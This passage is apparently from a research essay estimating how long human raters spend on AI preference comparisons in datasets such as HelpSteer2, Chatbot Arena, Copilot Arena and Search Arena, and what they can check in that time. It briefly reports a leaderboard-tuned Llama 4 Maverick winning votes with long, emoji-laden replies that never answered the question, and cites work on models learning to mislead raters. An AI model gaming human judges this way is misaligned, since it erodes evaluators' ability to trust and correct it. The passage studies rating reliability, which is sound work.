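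Besides reading, HelpSteer2 raters scored each output from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that raters then chose one of seven options, from one output being much better to neither being valid, and justified the choice in writing. At three seconds each, the ten scores for a pair take half a minute, and a 30-word justification takes another 45 seconds at a typing speed of 40 words a minute. With reading, the total is about 4 minutes before any checking.

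HelpSteer3 asked for a justification of 10 to 50 words, which takes 15 to 75 seconds at the same typing speed. A general comparison would therefore take 4.5 to 5.5 minutes. Both estimates assume that raters read everything once.

### Checking facts in HelpSteer

The instructions for both datasets encouraged raters to check facts. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues told raters to search the internet whenever they were unsure whether something was correct, and ranked correctness second in importance, after following the user's instructions. HelpSteer3's raters could also search the web, but could not use language models. These rules don't help when a rater feels sure of a false claim and so has no reason to look it up.

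The HelpSteer2 instructions include an example with two answers about photosynthesis, one of about 250 words and the other of about 120. According to the sample justification, both are correct, and the longer one is better because of its style, formatting and additional facts. Reading both takes a minute and a half. The answers contain more than 20 sentences, most of which make a claim about biology, and looking up 20 claims at 30 seconds each would take 10 minutes. A biologist could skip the searches, but HelpSteer2 didn't ask for biologists, so an ordinary rater who followed the instructions would probably have looked up only the few claims that seemed doubtful.

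In HelpSteer2, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness scores was 0.94, compared with 0.85 in the original dataset. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that accuracy matters more once nearly all outputs are coherent. But raters could also produce a high correlation by basing both scores on one general impression, which would take much less time than careful checking, and the correlation alone can't show which they did.

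The researchers created much of the high agreement in these datasets by filtering, so it doesn't settle the question either. For the HelpSteer2 choices, three to five people judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments closest to each other. They then dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. With judgments of −1, −3, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which are four points apart, so they would drop the pair. These steps raised weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily, from 0.489 to 0.843 without anyone spending more time judging.

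Filtering increases the rater time behind each published pair. HelpSteer2 left out about half of the annotations collected for it, so the three that remain for each pair represent about six collected. At 4 minutes each, that is 24 minutes of work per published pair, though each rater had only 4 minutes to look for mistakes.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has two outputs per prompt instead of the four in the original HelpSteer, because Wang and colleagues wanted to reduce the mental load on raters. Toloka, a data-labelling company, describes the same decision for one of its own projects in *Modeling human preference*. Annotators compared five models one pair at a time because judging all five at once would have been much harder. Pairwise comparison requires repeated reading, since each of the five outputs appears in four of the ten possible pairs.

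### OpenAssistant and PRISM

OpenAssistant is a collection of more than 10,000 branching conversations. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study that reused some of its answers, describes the original raters as volunteers who ranked replies and also labelled messages for quality and safety. Because they were unpaid, their rating time can't be estimated from wages. An estimate from their total hours would not be much better, because that total would include time spent on the other tasks.

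PRISM, a collection of 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, includes timing data. In *prism alignment*, a copy on Hugging Face, the record of one conversation about wealth inequality contains the numbers 401.07 and 6.68. The first is about 60 times the second, so they are almost certainly the same duration in seconds and minutes.

The 401 seconds appear to cover the whole conversation. The record also contains the number 5, probably the number of turns, which would make the average about 80 seconds per turn. As in Anthropic's dialogues, a turn includes writing a message and waiting for a reply, so the judging time must be shorter. The total may also include the time the participant spent scoring outputs from 0 to 100 on qualities such as fluency and factuality, and writing a comment. One conversation out of 8,011 can't establish a typical time, but the same calculation on the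 full data could set an upper limit on judging time per turn.

In the table below, each time covers one rater's work on one pair, except for PRISM, where it covers one whole conversation.

| Dataset | Raters | Work besides the choice | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers, half of the judgments by people with a relevant graduate degree | Strength of preference, three further verdicts, justifications | Recorded for each annotation | Logged |
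| CH-Wang and colleagues, plain version | Annotators | None | 7.0 minutes | Logged |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, full version | Four annotators | About 10 highlights, 40 ticked reasons and a short explanation | 7.6 minutes | Logged |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 Scale AI contractors | Ten scores and a justification | About 4 minutes, without checking | Inferred from length |
| HelpSteer3, general questions | Scale AI contractors | Justification of 10 to 50 words | 4.5 to 5.5 minutes, without checking | Inferred from length |
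| PRISM, one conversation | Study participant | Writing messages, scoring outputs, a comment | 6.7 minutes for the conversation | Logged |

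## Votes on Chatbot Arena and similar sites

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, relies on votes from unpaid visitors who decide for themselves what makes an answer good. Most of the raters described so far were paid and followed instructions about what to look for.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can pick either answer, call a tie, mark both as bad or, if undecided, continue the conversation before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In return, visitors get free use of more than 50 models. Chiang and colleagues wanted voting to be easy, and thought it would be difficult to hold so many people to one set of criteria.

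LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it had collected over three million votes by the time of that study. Arena ranks models from these votes using the formula that developers use to train reward models, except that it gives each model one score instead of scoring every answer separately.

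### One timestamp per vote

Neither the 2024 paper nor the descriptions of the main data releases give the time between answer and vote. The first release has 33,000 conversations, each with data including the full text, the vote, an anonymized user ID and one timestamp (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*, 2023). LMSYS (2024) released over 55,000 conversations for a competition to predict votes. Another log covers 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), it omits the text but includes the length of both answers, a code for the voter and one timestamp per vote.

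Arena (2025) released another 140,000 votes, but its list of key fields doesn't include voting time. The data do give each vote's position in its session. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to ask a follow-up question after voting, and two new models then answer it with the winning answer as context. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session. Arena's leaderboard history, released later, contains almost three years of rankings, not individual votes.

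A single timestamp isn't enough to tell how long a vote took, but the gap between two consecutive votes by the same person gives an upper limit for the second. If someone votes at 2:00:00 and again at 2:00:40, the second vote took at most 40 seconds, including writing the prompt and waiting for the answers. The large log has about 3.7 votes per voter code, so it should contain many such pairs. They would be especially informative about frequent voters. The most active 1% of codes cast 22% of the votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed, or roughly 70 votes each.

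The method can count two colleagues in one office as a single, very fast voter, because LMSYS derives the codes from network addresses. A long gap is also weak evidence of how long a comparison took, because the visitor may have been doing something else.

### What the length of the answers implies

The average answer in Chiang and colleagues' data had 269 tokens, or about 202 words. Visitors already know their own prompt, so the minimum reading time covers only the two answers:

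2 × 202 / 238 = 1.7 minutes, or 102 seconds

Visitors can do some of this reading before the answers are complete, because the text usually appears as the model writes it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the median visitor to compar:IA, a similar site run by the French Ministry of Culture, waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers. An average reader reads about 103 words in that time. If Chatbot Arena's answers arrived at the same pace, a visitor who began reading at once would need another 76 seconds after the text stopped. Someone who voted sooner must have read unusually fast or skipped some of the text. This estimate is rough because it combines answer lengths from one site with waiting times from another.

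*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), another study of compar:IA, reports that 11.2% of 137,293 conversations continued after the vote. In those conversations, counting the full text would overstate how much visitors had to read before choosing.

### Copilot Arena: seven seconds for code

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured voting times in *Copilot Arena*. Their free extension for a popular code editor shows a programmer two possible continuations of the code, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the upper one and Shift+Tab the lower, and either counts as a vote. Programmers usually ignore both and keep typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, about one for every 390 suggestions the extension served.

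The median vote came 7 seconds after the suggestions appeared. The extension shows the two suggestions only once both are complete, so this figure includes reading time but no time spent watching text arrive. Seven seconds is enough to read about 28 words of prose, and by default a suggestion can be up to 20 lines of code long. In that time, a programmer who already knows what the next line should be can recognize it but can't run it, so the vote doesn't reflect faults found later.

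Users chose the upper suggestion 86% of the time, although the extension placed the two models in random order. Suppose that a share f of votes goes to the upper suggestion whatever it contains, and that the rest depend on quality and so split evenly between the two positions:

f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.86, which gives f = 0.72

Under this simple model, position alone decided almost three quarters of the votes. Random placement keeps this from favouring any one AI model, but those votes don't show which code was better.

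Chi and colleagues doubt that people were pressing Tab automatically, because the median time for choosing the upper suggestion was 6 seconds. The time for choosing the lower one was 9 seconds. It rose when the two suggestions were very similar, as one would expect if people were comparing them, but the time for choosing the upper one did not. Many users may have spent several seconds reading the upper suggestion and accepted it as good enough without comparing it with the lower one.

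### RSI Arena: rejecting votes that came too fast

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filtered votes by voting time. The researchers had ten AI agents each train a chatbot, then invited people at a research conference and online to compare the results. The site works like Chatbot Arena, but the researchers counted a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers. If most votes from a browser failed this test, they dropped all of that browser's votes.

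In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed all the checks, so at most 23% were too fast by the researchers' standard. The true share was probably lower, because the researchers rejected some votes for other reasons. In the second round, 1,319 of 1,444 passed, so at most 9% were too fast. These voters were probably more careful than most, since many were presumably researchers attending the conference.

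Huang and colleagues also tested attention by including some pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 261 of 269 of these tests. Because a glance is enough to pass, the result rules out random clicking but not skimming.

### Search Arena: votes on answers with citations

On 18 March 2025, Chatbot Arena opened a separate tab for models that search the web and cite their sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 24,069 conversations the tab collected by 8 May, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. The conversations cover 13 models and about 70 languages, and 58% of the prompts are in English. Users voted on 12,652 of the conversations, just over half. The released data include the pages the models retrieved, but the paper doesn't report how long people took to vote.

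Answers to requests for a simple fact averaged 168 words, so reading two of them takes 1.4 minutes. Answers to requests for analysis averaged 393 words, so reading two takes 3.3 minutes. Neither time includes opening any sources. Only 19% of the prompts asked for a simple fact.

Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to the rating formula to find out which ones voters rewarded. A positive coefficient for a feature means that answers with more of it tend to beat otherwise equally rated opponents. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for number of citations. Length mattered less for factual questions, with a coefficient of 0.156.

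The researchers then tested whether the citations supported the claims beside them. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had a language model split each answer into claims and compare every claim with its source. The model labelled the source as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it:

| Relation of source to claim | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Supports it | 0.29 |
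| Irrelevant to it | 0.27 |
| Contradicts it | Not significant |

If the features are scaled as in Arena's own leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either supporting or irrelevant citations raises an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Voters therefore seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Recognizing some of the irrelevant citations required opening the cited page, because the page was on a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond what it said. Two answers to a factual question had about 11 citations between them, so checking each citation for 30 seconds would take almost six minutes.

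Miroyan and colleagues emphasize that the result is a correlation. Answers with more citations may also contain more useful material, which voters could reward without looking at the citations. Mistakes by the labelling model would make the two coefficients look more alike, since some of the "irrelevant" citations would be supporting ones.

Voters also favoured answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. After looking at some of the losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old to cover recent events. If so, voters were responding sensibly to the content.

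Another experiment suggests that voters liked web search for more than its citations. The researchers placed two versions of the same model, one with search and one without, in the ordinary Chatbot Arena and hid the citations. The two did about equally well overall, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the one without and 245 ties. On factual questions, however, voters preferred the version with search, whose answers typically had more exact figures, dates and names. Voters could notice this precision without checking whether the details were right.

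### Do voters read before they vote?

Surge AI argues that visitors to the site spend "two seconds skimming" and then click on their favourite. It says the easiest ways to win are to write more, add bold headings and bullet points, and use emojis. The critique gives no timing data and does not mention that Surge AI sells human rating services of its own. Two seconds is enough to read eight words. Rejection rates in RSI Arena suggest that most votes there took far longer, though that site had different visitors.

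The examples in Surge AI's critique are more convincing. One winning answer stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Seeing the error takes no research or arithmetic, because the round pan would fit inside the rectangular one with room left over. The voter evidently did not picture the pans, or did not care. Surge AI also describes a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard. When asked for the time, it gave a long reply with bullet points and emojis that never answered the question.

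Surge AI's staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes or whether it counted ties and votes rejecting both answers. If it left those out, 48% agreement is no better than tossing a coin. If it counted all four possible votes, 48% is much better than chance. About 64% of Chatbot Arena votes pick a winner, 19% are ties and 17% reject both answers, so two people voting at random in those proportions would agree only 27% of the time.

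**Style control.** Arena accepts that voters favour long and heavily formatted answers, and corrects for it statistically. For each pair, it calculates how much the answers differ in length and in the number of headings, list items and bold passages. The difference in length, for example, is:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An answer of 300 words against one of 100 has a length difference of 0.5. Arena adds these differences to the rating formula and estimates how much each one influences votes, so that a model's score reflects how it would do against an opponent with the same style. The length coefficient that Arena published in 2024 was 0.249. If two models were equally rated, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would therefore win 56% of votes. The coefficients for the three kinds of formatting were 0.031 or less, so these figures support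 Surge AI's complaint about length more than its complaint about formatting.

Style control has been the default on the leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, who used the same method. In their first round of voting, a chatbot trained by NVIDIA staff scored 1,182 without style control, and the best one trained by an AI agent scored 1,161. With it, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094. Arena has since developed a similar adjustment for the emotional tone of answers.

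Style control takes away part of the advantage that longer answers deserve when they contain more of what the visitor needed. It also does nothing about false claims in answers of ordinary length. It leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains a model on the released data still has to deal with the preference for length. Making sure that voters have time to read does not remove that preference either. In RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner.

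Surge AI also objects that nobody removes careless voters. Chiang and colleagues did develop a test for unusual voters, which compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. A visitor who skims but tends to prefer the same models as everyone else would pass. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) calls voters who don't try "apathetic" and concludes that their number can't be estimated from existing data.

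**Agreement with experts.** Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 pairs that visitors had already voted on, and to check the facts with a search engine. The students took three to five minutes per pair on average. Reading an average prompt and two answers takes about two minutes, which leaves one to three minutes for checking. The students agreed with the visitors' votes 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes are of decent quality, and attribute most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors.

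These rates look better than they are, because the pairs were unusually easy. Each one matched GPT-4-Turbo, then among the best models, with a clearly weaker one. Against Llama-2-13b, visitors chose GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time. If both had voted at those rates without looking at the particular answers, they would have agreed in:

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6% of cases

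| Visitors compared with | Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Actual agreement | Expected from these rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Llama-2-13b | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Expert 2 | Llama-2-13b | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Expert 1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Expert 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.1% | 70.7% |

The calculation ignores ties, which the paper may have counted differently in its two sets of figures. Still, much of the agreement seems to reflect a shared view of which model is better overall. A leaderboard depends on such a shared view, but it is weaker evidence that visitors judged each pair carefully. In Search Arena, where the models were closer in quality, three experts agreed with voters on 68% of 100 pairs, excluding ties.

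Miroyan and colleagues don't regard the remaining disagreement as simple error, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intention behind it. An outside expert has to guess whether someone who asks about a disease is a worried patient or a medical student, and may prefer an answer that is too long or too technical for that person. Voters who wrote the prompt themselves have an advantage over paid raters here, and they also save time because they don't have to work out what the question means. Knowing the intention helps them much less in judging accuracy, since people who ask a factual question, such as how two cake pans compare, usually don't know the answer.

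Voters have not become less discriminating over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed votes on pairs of models that never changed. In 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.9 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes stayed flat. More careless voting should have moved that share towards 50%. However, the "stronger" model is the one the same public rated higher, so a steady share doesn't show that voters noticed factual errors.

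An experiment on compar:IA is more direct evidence of how voters judge accuracy. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either streamed a new answer or showed the stored one all at once. *Worth the Wait?* compares 265 texts that each appeared both ways. On average, they won 57% of decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. The site's designers had expected fast answers to do better. Voters also called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared all at once. They may have given streamed answers credit for apparent effort, or skimmed answers that appeared all at once. The votes are consistent with either explanation.

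## The datasets side by side

Rating times in the datasets described so far range from 7 seconds for a pair of code suggestions in Copilot Arena to 10 minutes for a pair of WebGPT answers. The table lists the datasets from slowest to fastest, followed by two with no usable time. Times are averages or typical values unless marked as medians, and a dash means no usable figure. The "comparisons" column counts each rater's judgment of a pair separately, so a pair that three people judged counts three times.

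| Dataset | Time per comparison | Evidence | Words read | Seconds per 100 words | Comparisons | Rater hours | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 10 min | Reported | 1,100 | 55 | 21,548 | 3,600 | 73% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, full version | 7.6 min | Logged | 830 or more | 55 or less | — | — | 73.5% |
| Short stories | 5.2 min (median) | Logged | 1,070 | 29 | 420 | 36 | 51.9% |
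| HelpSteer3, general questions | 4.5–5.5 min | Inferred from length | 1,000 | — | — | — | — |
| Reddit summaries | 4 min | Inferred | 340 | 70 | 64,832 | 4,300 | 72% |
| Chatbot Arena, expert check | 3–5 min | Reported | 480 | 38–63 | 320 | 16–27 | 79–90% |
| HelpSteer2 | 4 min | Inferred from length | 620 | — | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, red-team | Up to 2.5 min, with writing | Inferred | — | — | 44,000 | Up to 1,800 | — |
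| Book passages | 1.8 min | Reported | 250 | 44 | — | — | — |
| PreferRead | 1–2 min | Inferred from reading speed | 356 | 18–34 | 3,000 | 50–100 | 62.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.2 min per pair | Inferred | 50 per pair | 150 | 510,000 | 10,000 | 72.6% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 1 min | Inferred | 270 | 22 | 118,000 | 2,000 | 63%, with researchers |
| He and colleagues, helpful | 57 s | Logged | — | — | 2,100 | 33 | About 53%, three options |
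| Copilot Arena | 7 s (median) | Logged | — | — | 11,604 | 23 | — |
| MultiPref | — | Logged | — | — | 41,844 | — | — |
| Chatbot Arena, votes | — | — | 400 | — | Over 3 million | — | 73–83%, with experts |

Several rows depend on assumptions. For InstructGPT, the figures assume that half of the project's 20,000 hours went into ranking and that raters ranked five outputs at a time, which gives ten pairs. The book row spreads the words as well as the time, because three comparisons share one passage and three summaries:

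(450 + 3 × 96) / 3 = 246 words per comparison

The Anthropic row uses the average reply length from PreferRead. The HelpSteer rows have no time per word because their times were calculated from word counts, and dividing them by word count would mostly return the assumed reading speed.

The datasets with the best time measurements are also the smallest. The three rows with both a logged time and a known number of comparisons total less than 100 hours of judging. WebGPT, the Reddit summaries, InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful dialogues total about 20,000 hours, but their times are all reported or inferred rather than logged.

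### Time per comparison and time per word

An average adult takes about 25 seconds to read 100 words, so raters can use any time beyond that to reread, think, check or write. Ranking the datasets by time per 100 words changes their order considerably. Comparing two short stories took longer than comparing two Reddit summaries, but raters spent only 29 seconds per 100 words on the stories, which leaves 4 seconds after one reading. The Reddit raters spent an estimated 70 seconds per 100 words, which leaves 45. That estimate assumes 4 minutes per comparison, which is uncertain, but even at 1.9 minutes they would have spent 32 seconds per 100 words.

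InstructGPT is one of the fastest datasets per comparison but the slowest per word, the largest change in rank of any dataset here. A rater takes almost 12 minutes to read about 480 words and rank five outputs, or about 150 seconds per 100 words, but each ranking counts as ten comparisons. The word count assumes that the models' answers were as long as the contractors' example answers. If they were twice as long, the time would fall to 87 seconds per 100 words, which is still the highest in the table.

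Raters spent about ten times as long on each WebGPT comparison as on each comparison in Anthropic's helpful dialogues. The WebGPT comparisons had four times as many words, so raters spent about 2.5 times as long per word.

Time per word is the better guide to whether raters could have read everything, but it overstates reading time more for datasets with short texts. Choosing an option or writing a note takes about as long for 50 words as for 500, so it adds more time per word when the texts are short.

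### Why the times differ

Much of the difference in time per comparison comes from how much there is to read besides the outputs. In WebGPT, the references make up about 70% of the words. In the summarization data, a Reddit post is about four times as long as the two summaries together.

*InstructGPT*-style rankings save time only if ranking more outputs doesn't take disproportionately longer. *Beyond Labels* (2026) tested whether ranking time grows with the square of the number of options, as it does for simple sorting programs, or linearly, as it might if people spend most of the time reading or viewing the options. The linear model fitted better, so the time per pair should keep falling as the list gets longer.

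Giving reasons can add almost nothing to the time a comparison takes, or it can account for most of it. Highlighting passages and ticking reasons added 36 seconds in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues. In the study by He and colleagues, explaining choices aloud brought the average total for a helpful pair to 333 seconds. If they had published only that total, their dataset would be one of the slowest in the table instead of one of the fastest.

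Finally, the time raters spend depends on who decides when they stop and what they gain by stopping early. OpenAI paid its Reddit and WebGPT raters by the hour, and they spent an estimated 70 and 55 seconds per 100 words, respectively. Raters who earned a fixed amount, as most did for Anthropic's dialogues, PreferRead and the short stories, spent between 18 and 34 seconds. This difference is consistent with fixed fees encouraging haste, but the hourly projects also asked raters to do more, such as write notes on each summary or mark individual claims. Visitors to Copilot Arena earn nothing by voting and can stop as soon as one suggestion looks good enough.

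### Does more time go with more agreement?

Eight datasets in the table have both a time per comparison and a roughly comparable agreement rate. The rank correlation between time and agreement is about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Leaving out the short stories, where raters agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, raises it to about 0.6. Neither value is high enough to rule out chance with so few datasets.

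Agreement is between 72% and 73% in OpenAI's Reddit, WebGPT and InstructGPT projects, although the time per comparison ranges from about one minute to ten. These figures don't show that eight or nine of WebGPT's ten minutes were wasted.

One reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Developers give raters more time when there is more to judge, so the added difficulty can offset the benefit of the extra time. Suppose that spending ten minutes instead of four raises agreement by 5 points on any given pair, but that long answers with sources lower it by 5 because they are harder to judge. The two projects would then have the same agreement rate, even though the extra time helped.

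Within a single dataset, too, length alone can make slow judgments look less reliable. In MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues found that agreement was slightly lower for longer texts (a correlation of −0.07 within one rater's work), which also took longer to judge.

Raters also differ within each project. Agreement differed by almost 5 points between InstructGPT's two groups of contractors, and agreement with researchers in the Reddit project varied by about 20 points across raters and pairs. With this much variation, the near-identical averages could easily be a coincidence.

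The rules for ties also change the figures. Without ties, WebGPT's rate might be nearer 79%. He and colleagues offered three options, and on helpful pairs a rater departed from the majority of the three people who judged the pair 23.3% of the time. Each such departure means that only one of the three possible pairings of raters agrees, so the agreement rate is about:

1 − 2 × 0.233 = 53%

Chance agreement is 33% among three equally popular options and 50% between two. Relative to chance, 53% agreement with three options is about as good as 65% with two, which is close to the 62.5% in PreferRead. We derived the 62.5% from the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 that De Langis and colleagues report. Like kappa, alpha measures agreement beyond chance.

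How often a rater calls a tie is partly a personal habit. In the study by He and colleagues, ten raters worked on both helpful and harmless pairs, and those who called many ties on one kind tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). A project that counts ties can therefore get a different agreement rate just by hiring different people.

A fair test would randomly assign time limits to similar raters judging the same pairs, then compare their choices with known correct answers. Measuring only agreement between raters would not be enough, because raters who miss the same error also agree.

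### How often raters agree with themselves

Some disagreement between raters would remain even if they had identical tastes, because people don't always make the same choice twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) measured this directly. Its participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant, such as recent events and preferences.

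Three days later, ten people repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). The standard error is about 5 percentage points, but the true figure is probably higher because each person contributed several comparisons.

The simple model used earlier for the Reddit raters also works here, with p as the chance that a person reports their own stable preference:

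p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.80

One choice in five would then go against the person's own stable preference. Two people with the same preferences and the same consistency would agree only 68% of the time, slightly less than OpenAI's raters did. Much of the disagreement in preference datasets could therefore come from individual raters being inconsistent rather than from differences of opinion.

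The model may overestimate the inconsistency. Participants could also rate the answers about the same, and switching from a slight preference to a tie presumably counted as inconsistent. If that happened in 8 of the 75 repeats, participants chose the same answer in 51 of the other 67, or 76%. But some people may have remembered their first choice, which would make them look more consistent than they were. Answers that use personal information may also be unusually hard to judge consistently, so the 68% figure may not hold for all preference data.

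People repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" (34 of 46) and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better" (17 of 29). The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" choices, which left 291 of 673 decided judgments.

That model predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. But a model could exceed the repeat rate. By the formula above, 73.9% implies that people report their stable preference about 85% of the time, so a model that always predicted the stable preference would match about 85% of choices. The repeat rate is lower because it compares two noisy judgments, while the model's prediction would add no noise.

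The study's whole task took roughly 30 minutes. The 87 participants whose work the researchers kept made at least nine judgments each on average, so they spent at most about three minutes on each judgment. The actual time must be well below that, because participants also had to build a profile and enter recent events from their lives. The study can't show whether more time would have made people more consistent, because the researchers did not vary the time.

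### Time limits in commercial rating

Press reports on raters for Google's AI products give time limits for individual tasks, not averages like those in the table. The reports are based on interviews and internal documents rather than published data.

Alba (2023), in the Bloomberg story *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot. The raters worked for outside companies such as Appen and Accenture, and six of them said their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown over the previous year. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarizes a report by Insider, gives a range of 60 seconds to several minutes per task. One rater complained of needing three hours of research for a 60-second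 task.

A rater can read about 710 words in three minutes. That is enough time to read an average pair of Chatbot Arena answers once with over a minute left, but not to read two WebGPT answers with their references. In sixty seconds, a rater can read about 240 words, little more than one Chatbot Arena answer. A three-minute limit would have interrupted many WebGPT comparisons but few of those in the study by He and colleagues, where the median was 47 seconds. The comparison is approximate because some of Google's tasks involved a single answer and the reports don't say how common the shortest limits were.

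The instructions Alba quotes fit short deadlines. Raters were supposed to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. One example answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines treated as a minor error.

Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, wrote to Congress that the required speed could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He also said an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. It also said the ratings did not directly affect its models' output, that it had many other ways to improve accuracy, and that some workers may have been rating tone or presentation instead of accuracy. None of the statements Alba quotes addresses the three-minute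 deadlines.

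## What raters can and cannot check in the time they have

Whether a three-minute deadline is too short depends on what the rater has to judge. Anyone can see within seconds that an answer is rude or badly laid out, but checking all its facts can take half an hour.

### Sorting properties by the cost of checking them

| Property of the output | What the rater has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, tone, formatting, refusal to answer | Glance at the output | Seconds |
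| Relevance to the request | Read the prompt and the output once | 25 seconds per 100 words |
| Faithfulness to a short source | Read the source as well | 86 seconds for a Reddit post and two summaries |
| One factual claim | Find evidence and compare the claim with it | 3 minutes, with likely pages already found |
| One citation | Open the cited page and look for the claim | Up to about 3 minutes |
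| A calculation | Repeat it | As long as the calculation takes |
| A short program | Read it, write tests and run them | 9 minutes, with many bugs missed |
| A long piece of professional work | Go through it with the request and the reference files | 109 minutes |

Raters agree less about properties that take more work to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in model outputs. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. The researchers point out that a refusal is obvious, whereas checking facts takes far more effort.

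The three minutes per claim come from Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They took questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, had language models answer them, and split the answers into 1,952 separate claims. Three professional annotators each labelled every claim, which took 294 hours in total:

294 × 60 / 5,856 labels = 3.0 minutes per label

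Software had already collected up to ten pages per claim from vetted websites, so the annotators did not have to search. They went through the pages in order until they could decide. The researchers had left out PDF files because documents of dozens of pages would have taken too long. Even so, the pages did not settle 29% of the claims in the final dataset. A rater who has to search for pages would probably need longer, although the annotators also spent some of their time copying out evidence and rating each claim's importance.

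In other projects, the time needed to check facts seems to vary widely. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), freelancers with fact-checking experience took three to five minutes to label all the facts in a model-written paragraph. Assuming ten facts per paragraph, which is a guess, each fact took 18 to 30 seconds. Two freelancers agreed on 74% to 85% of the labels, depending on the model, so the quick labels were not always reliable. For *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), the researchers tried the work themselves on ten examples and found it "extremely time-consuming". They also warn that someone scanning search results by eye can easily miss the most relevant passage.

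Checking a citation should usually take less than three minutes, because the rater has one page to read instead of up to ten. Raters sometimes skip even the easiest checks. Anthropic's workers, for example, seem not to have checked for broken links.

The nine-minute figure for programs comes from students in an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The 109-minute figure for long professional work comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025).

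### Twenty claims and three budgets

Suppose that a rater compares two answers of 150 words, each with ten claims that need checking. Ten is a realistic number, since the answers in the study by Niwa and colleagues had 11.3 claims on average. Checking everything would take:

20 claims × 3 minutes = 60 minutes

Now take three budgets from the datasets described earlier. Professional raters spent roughly 50 seconds on a pair from Anthropic's dialogues, a Reddit or HelpSteer2 comparison took an estimated 4 minutes, and a WebGPT comparison took 10. Reading 300 words once uses up 76 seconds. The last two columns show how many claims the rater can finish checking in the remaining time, first at 3 minutes per claim and then at an optimistic 30 seconds:

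| Budget | Left after reading | Claims checked at 3 minutes | Claims checked at 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 4 minutes | 164 seconds | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 10 minutes | 524 seconds | 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

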